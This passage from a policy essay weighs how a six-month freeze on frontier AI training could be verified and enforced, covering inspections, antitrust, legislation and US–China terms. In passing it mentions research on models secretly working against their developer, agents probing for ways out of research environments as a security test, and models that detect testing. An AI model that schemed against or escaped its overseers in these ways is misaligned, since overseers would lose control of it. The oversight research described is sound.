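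OpenAI signed similar agreements in November with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes all four agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. He thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, but he considers the accord much weaker than Altman's pledge.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right for a freeze, since an evaluator that earned money by selling a company's products would gain if those products improved.

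None of these teams has the job of enforcing a freeze. Apollo, for instance, is studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. But people with this kind of access could also compare the register with the models that staff use, read the list of running jobs, and ask researchers what a particular job is for.

Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork. This objection is strong for a full review of a company's safety but weaker for a freeze, because the evaluators would have a narrower question to answer and the company should have few large training jobs to explain. The team would still need enough people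 to cover nights and several sites, and it would need access for the whole six months.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people reports it is 94%. With ten people, it is only 10%. Insider reports are therefore much more likely to expose a new pretraining run than a small fine-tuning job.

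A company that hands more of its research to AI has fewer employees who could report a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse tasks that would breach the freeze and to report them. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the breach.

The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, provide anonymous channels, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but this supervision might also prevent the researcher from speaking freely. Baker and his co-authors want employees to meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government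 cannot easily silence the employees. In a freeze, some of these meetings should be private.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they remain. Intelligence agencies can also help detect violations. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

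### Access and secrecy

CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because a useful training method may be simple enough to remember. Governments also have military secrets to protect. During a freeze, stealing the best existing model would be the quickest way to catch up, since the thief would not have to train anything.

The simplest precautions limit what inspectors can take away. In OpenAI's summer pilot, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used the company's devices and never took them off the premises. The draft treaty would prohibit inspectors from removing storage devices from a training facility. Both the requesting country and the inspected country would have to approve the team for a challenge inspection. More sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automated checks and fewer visits from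 foreigners.

For tests that need the weights, Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that the inspectors and the developer both guard. The inspectors supply and secure the machines, so the developer cannot tamper with the test. The developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. Only a short result leaves the cluster. Twenty pass-or-fail results contain 20 bits, while a terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion, so nobody could realistically copy a model through the results. The same arrangement would let an independent body run secret questions or texts on rival companies' models.

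In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed these clusters as something to be built. A simpler version uses confidential computing, a chip feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing one another's. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, so the method is better suited to partners that broadly trust each other than to rival states.

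Searching evaluators when they leave cannot stop them from remembering what they saw. Companies could require them to wait a year or two before joining a rival. Inspectors could also use AI auditors and erase their memory after each job, though it is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough. Redaction rules should let a company withhold a training method, but not the finding that it breached the freeze.

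### One company, several companies and rival states

A single company could let outsiders verify its own freeze within weeks by publishing fingerprints, opening its job records and giving evaluators access to every model. Most of this requires only the company's consent. Outsiders would still depend on the company to show them all its computers, and it could end the arrangement at any time. The company would also learn nothing about its rivals, a problem OpenAI complained about after its own pause in September.

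If rival AI developers are all in one country, its government can demand chip sales records, question cloud providers and punish false statements. The logs of a cloud company with no stake in a developer are good evidence of what that developer did. Employees often move between companies and may know what their former colleagues are working on. The companies would not have to trust one another, only an inspector that protected all their secrets equally well. The main obstacle is that the government needs legal authority for these checks before the freeze starts.

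Inspectors lose most of these advantages when the freeze is between rival states. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for cases in which a government may direct chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers to work together to deceive inspectors. Sales records and company logs are then much weaker evidence, and each side has to rely more on its own intelligence agencies, its own equipment and its own people at the other's sites. A neutral agency might seem less threatening, but it would take longer to set up and could not match the intelligence services of a major power. For a six-month freeze, the United States and China would probably have to inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear treaties.

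## Enforcement and the six-month term

If inspectors find a breach in month three of a six-month freeze, only three months remain to act on it, and regulators and courts usually take longer than that. The freeze therefore needs somebody with the power to make a developer stop within days. Whether anybody has that power depends on who imposed the freeze.

### An agreement among companies

The companies could agree on a freeze faster than any legislature could pass one, but their agreement might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pact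 to slow AI as one of these, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. A freeze is especially at risk because the companies would be promising one another not to improve their products. According to the paper, a court would look very differently at companies that invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued the companies that make them. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the four companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when rival executives endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. This evidence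 seems weak, since the executives endorsed a direction but set no limit on anyone's models. A signed six-month freeze would give the next plaintiffs much better evidence. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called the bid "moat-digging" and suspects the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

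Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. One expert also doubted that regulators may offset harm to competition with other benefits, such as safety, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the department's antitrust division, argues instead that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are therefore good for competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

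If one company broke the pact in month two, the others could denounce it publicly, but they would struggle to enforce the agreement because courts generally refuse to uphold contracts that violate antitrust law. They would probably resume training. The companies that kept the pact could even owe more than the one that broke it, since private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. An antitrust inquiry can last for years, so any penalty would come after the freeze ended, but the fear of one might stop companies from signing. It would be safer for each company to freeze alone, or for companies to lobby Congress together for a compulsory freeze, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying.

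### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* makes clear that it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company trains large base models.

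None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become. A signatory could double its model's ability in six months without breaking the accord, provided the controls worked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If a company broke its promises, its auditor would report to the company's own board. The FTC can sometimes punish companies whose broken promises deceive the public, but such a case is unlikely to finish within six months.

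The accord might be more useful as a starting point. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps". The auditors and board committees could later help check a freeze. But if the companies used their meetings to agree on a freeze, they would again face the antitrust problem, because a president's signature does not create an exemption from antitrust law.

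### American legislation

A law avoids that problem, since companies that obey it are not conspiring with each other. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, development would stop until a new federal department was ready to regulate it. That order doesn't work for a six-month freeze, because staffing the department could easily take the whole term. A short freeze needs an existing agency or a court that can act from the first day.

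Amodei's five principles come closer to providing the powers a freeze would need. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that his plan would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. An agency with that power could stop a forbidden run as soon as it found one. The fifth principle is to slow the frontier. Amodei considers limiting the computing power companies use to raise ability, but he prefers to prohibit models above certain ability levels unless they have suitable safeguards. According to UA.News, he would let the regulator set the levels, allow states to pass stricter rules, and keep companies liable for damage even if they complied. He rejects a freeze, but Congress could use the same powers to enforce one.

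Congress is unlikely to pass a freeze, even after the midterm elections. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the next Senate. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get them. But Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he expects that it would take another shocking incident to produce veto-proof majorities.

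In the meantime, Congress could attach smaller measures to spending bills, which are harder to veto, or question company staff under oath. Wiblin suggests asking, among other things, which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now and how much computation they are using. Honest answers would be a good start on a register for the freeze.

The law would also need penalties that work quickly. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the value of the breach. If a secret lead were worth $5 billion and inspectors had a 30% chance of noticing, the fine would have to be more than $16.7 billion, and the company could appeal for years. Emergency court orders are much faster. Within days, a judge could order the developer to stop the run and withdraw the improved model, with a further fine for each day of disobedience. The law could also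 extend the freeze for the offender alone. A company that trained illegally for 40 days might have to wait 80 days longer than its rivals, so it would lose more time than it had gained.

### An agreement that includes China

No court could order both the American and Chinese governments to comply. If one side broke the freeze, the other could complain, impose sanctions or resume its own development. Resuming development would end the freeze, but it is the only response sure to have much effect within six months, because a country cut off from new chips can keep using those it already has.

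The threat might still be enough if both governments would rather see both sides stop than both sides race. It works less well when a breach is hard to detect. For instance, a developer with 50,000 hidden chips could finish a very large training run in about two months. If the other side noticed only at the end, it would start about two months behind.

An agreement should therefore include a response to violations that doesn't end the agreement. For example, if inspectors found that one country had done a forbidden run, the other could do one of the same size under inspection, and both would then return to the freeze. This would limit the violator's advantage, but AI would still become more capable. It also wouldn't help much if the inspectors had found a stolen model. Theft is a real risk, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already taking model weights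 from American companies. Both sides would want better security before they relied on a freeze.

### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

AI companies have paused some of their own work three times in 2026. The details of OpenAI's first pause come mostly from its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers OpenAI's second pause, and WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covers Anthropic's.

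| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Who decided it could end | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment, for two weeks, and the company's largest planned run of that kind | Other development, more slowly | OpenAI | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Security repairs and tests by AI agents | OpenAI | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
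| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research runs and work on safety | Anthropic | Pretraining should start in January, but the company may extend the delay |

All three are training pauses by a single company, and none includes a test of whether ability rose. They do show that a developer can stop its most valuable work at short notice without switching off its products. The longest has lasted six weeks so far, less than a quarter of the proposed freeze.

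Outsiders had little to do with ending the pauses. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. It told the public on 23 October, 22 days after training had restarted, a delay twice as long as the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws during their summer pilot. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

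The pauses did produce useful work. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and OpenAI reported it. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though it does not attribute all of that to the delay. Six months would give the companies time to work on harder problems.

The evidence on whether pausing hurts a company is mixed. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. Investors were apparently not alarmed by the delay, but the price may have risen for other reasons, and a six-month halt would demand much more of them.

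### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before while they argued about rules. Three of those cases are similar enough to compare with the freeze, and each restricted what people could do.

| Moratorium | What it restricted | What a violator risked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | The disapproval of colleagues, and perhaps of funders and journals | The Asilomar guidelines, then American government guidelines in 1976 |
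| Nuclear testing, November 1958 to September 1961 | Test explosions by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | The other side would resume testing | A new round of tests, then a partial test ban in 1963 |
| Gain-of-function research, October 2014 to December 2017 | New US government funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Loss of government money | A special review of each risky proposal |

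The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging precedent. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did so for the roughly seven months it lasted. But the field was small, few people had money at stake, and a biologist who waited lost little except time. Frontier AI companies have tens of billions of dollars at stake and answer to shareholders.

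The nuclear moratorium looks more like a freeze between rival states. The United States carried out more than 30 tests in the weeks before it began, and a similar rush is likely before a freeze on AI. The parties had no agreed system of inspection. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, tested a bomb on 1 September, and carried out dozens more tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made. It must have prepared for these tests during the moratorium. The United States retaliated quickly, resuming its own tests two weeks after the Soviet Union did, but this restarted the arms race instead of restoring the moratorium.

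The gain-of-function pause came closest to restricting a result, because officials had to judge what an experiment was likely to do to a virus, which they found difficult. The pause halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue. It applied only to government money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue their work. A regulator who had to predict which training runs would raise AI ability would face similar requests for exceptions, backed by far more money.

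Replacing the gain-of-function pause with permanent rules took more than three years, and getting from the nuclear moratorium to a treaty took nearly five. Even the biologists, who had the easiest case, needed more than six months.

### The rebound argument

During a freeze, factories can still make chips, companies can still collect data, and researchers can still come up with ideas. When the freeze ends, developers can use all that has accumulated, and ability might rise much faster than usual. Critics conclude that a freeze would only delay progress by a few months and then make it more sudden and more dangerous.

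How serious this is depends on how much of the lost progress developers regain. Suppose they regain r months of it during the k months after a six-month freeze. Then

lasting delay = 6 − r months, and pace during the recovery = 1 + r/k times normal.

The table assumes that the recovery takes six months and that the best score on Epoch AI's index would normally rise by 7 points in that time.

| Progress regained | Lasting delay | Rise in the six months after the freeze | Pace during the recovery |
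|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | Four months | 9.3 points | 1.3 times normal |
| Four months | Two months | 11.7 points | 1.7 times normal |
| Six months | None | 14 points | Twice normal |

If developers made up all six months of lost progress within two months of the freeze ending, they would be making eight months of progress in two, four times the normal pace. People would have very little time to get used to one system before the next arrived.

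After the freeze, developers could regain roughly six months of lost progress at most, because without it they would have had the same chips by month six and six months' experience of training on them. Nobody has measured the fraction they would regain, but the growth rates used earlier allow a rough estimate. They imply that computation accounts for about 58% of the normal growth in effective compute, so chips that arrive during the freeze would be worth up to three and a half months of progress once it ends. If researchers also made half their usual progress on algorithms during the freeze, using theory and small experiments, the total would be nearly five months.

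This estimate is probably somewhat high. Large training runs take months, and developers learn from each one what to try in the next, so more chips would not let them do two generations' worth of learning at once. Investors might also order fewer chips if they feared that the freeze would continue. Amodei's forecast for Anthropic supports a lower estimate too, though he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound real and was talking about six weeks at one company. UA.News reports that he expects Anthropic's smaller research projects to make up for some of its delay, "but by no means all of it". But the Soviet tests of 1961 show that a determined party can prepare for the end of a moratorium while obeying it.

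I would not be surprised by any figure between two and five months, with the middle of that range the most likely.

The fraction also depends on the rules, because a freeze that barred large experiments on new training methods would leave developers with fewer tested ideas to use afterwards.

Supporters of a freeze can reply that time for safety work is valuable even if developers later regain all the lost progress. Suppose researchers need ten months to build a reliable monitor for the next generation of models, which would normally arrive in month six. Without a freeze, the monitor is four months late. If there is a six-month freeze and progress then runs at twice the normal pace until developers catch up, the models arrive in month nine and the monitor is only one month late. For a generation due in month 12, however, the freeze gains nothing, because ability has caught up by then. The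 argument therefore works better for problems that researchers could solve within about a year than for slower ones. It also depends on lessons from today's models applying to tomorrow's, which is safer to assume about patched software than about a model's motives.

### Six months and the time to set up inspection

Most of what is needed to check a freeze does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposal by OpenAI, found that the company had said much less about methods of measurement, thresholds and assessors than about the obligations that depend on them. Registering the chips would take up to 120 days under the draft treaty. An executive order of 29 September gave officials 60 days just to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". Politics adds further delays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,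 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

Starting the six months only once inspectors are ready would solve this, but a long wait would encourage a rush like the one before the nuclear moratorium. Governments could reduce the incentive to rush by setting the baseline on the day they announce the freeze. Developers would publish fingerprints of all their models that day, which takes almost no preparation, and start no new runs above 10^24 FLOP while inspectors began their work. The six months would begin when the chip register was complete. The restrictions would then last about ten months in total, and it would be more honest for governments to say so at the start.

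### The main objections

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that companies already have a strong incentive to fix badly behaved models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. The argument is reasonable where the customer suffers the harm, but it does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which was not the customer in OpenAI's evaluation. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case argue that less competition means fewer improvements for the same subscription price. A freeze would make some of this loss unavoidable, though companies could still compete on price, reliability and customer service.

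The objection that a freeze would let China catch up is harder to answer. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies observed the freeze and Chinese developers kept their pace, six months would use up half to all of that lead. A freeze that also bound China would answer the objection in principle, but requiring Chinese participation and inspection would make a freeze much less likely soon.

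Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the two companies to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The article adds that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, but a start-up may not be able to. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions the independence of the evaluators, and puts Anthropic's contract with Accenture at $1 billion over five years. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

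Tabarrok's reply is only partly reassuring, since a company can lobby both publicly and privately. The design of the freeze matters more. Townhall's article estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Under a world ceiling, Meta could use a six-month freeze to catch up, which a cartel of leading companies would have little reason to want. Drafters who take the charge of capture seriously should choose a world ceiling, exempt small developers from audits, and pay evaluators from a public fund.

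Finally, a freeze would delay real benefits. If a more capable model would have helped researchers find a drug six months sooner, some patients will die waiting for it. People could still use existing systems, which many organisations have hardly begun to do, but this would not help patients who needed the better model. A critic can fairly worry about both this delay and the rebound, but the two harms cannot both be at their worst. If developers soon regain all the lost progress, most of the benefits arrive only a little late. If they regain very little, the benefits are lost for longer, but the freeze has achieved a lasting delay.

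### Ending the freeze

A fixed date is the simplest way to end a freeze. Companies know how long they must wait, and nobody has to judge whether they have earned the right to continue. But the freeze ends even if researchers have learned nothing, and developers can prepare to start their largest runs as soon as it is over.

Ending it at a safety milestone avoids this, and turns the freeze into something like Pachocki's cap. Somebody then has to decide whether developers have reached the milestone. The companies would want an easy one, while people who oppose AI altogether would want one that nobody could meet. The biologists of 1975 agreed on conditions for resuming, but they could describe the physical containment each experiment needed. No comparable standard exists for an AI system that may detect when people are testing it.

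The third option is a vote on renewal, which makes the default important. If an American freeze expired unless Congress renewed it, a president who opposed it could veto the extension, and if it continued until Congress repealed it, a president who supported it could veto the repeal. Between countries, renewal would presumably need both governments' consent, so either could end the freeze by doing nothing. A sensible compromise is a fixed end date with one possible extension of perhaps three months, and a public report from the inspectors a month before the vote.

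None of these options settles what happens after the freeze, which critics have asked about. Amodei objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that nobody had a good use for the time, and the same objection would apply to a freeze that ended with no plan. The text of the freeze should list the work due by the end, such as a finished chip register, tests that can detect a modest rise in ability, and outside checks of whether people can still monitor the best models. It should also limit how fast ability can rise afterwards. If the ceiling rose by 1.2 points a month on Epoch's index, about the recent pace, developers could not quickly make up the lost months. This pacing would require inspectors to stay after the freeze ended.
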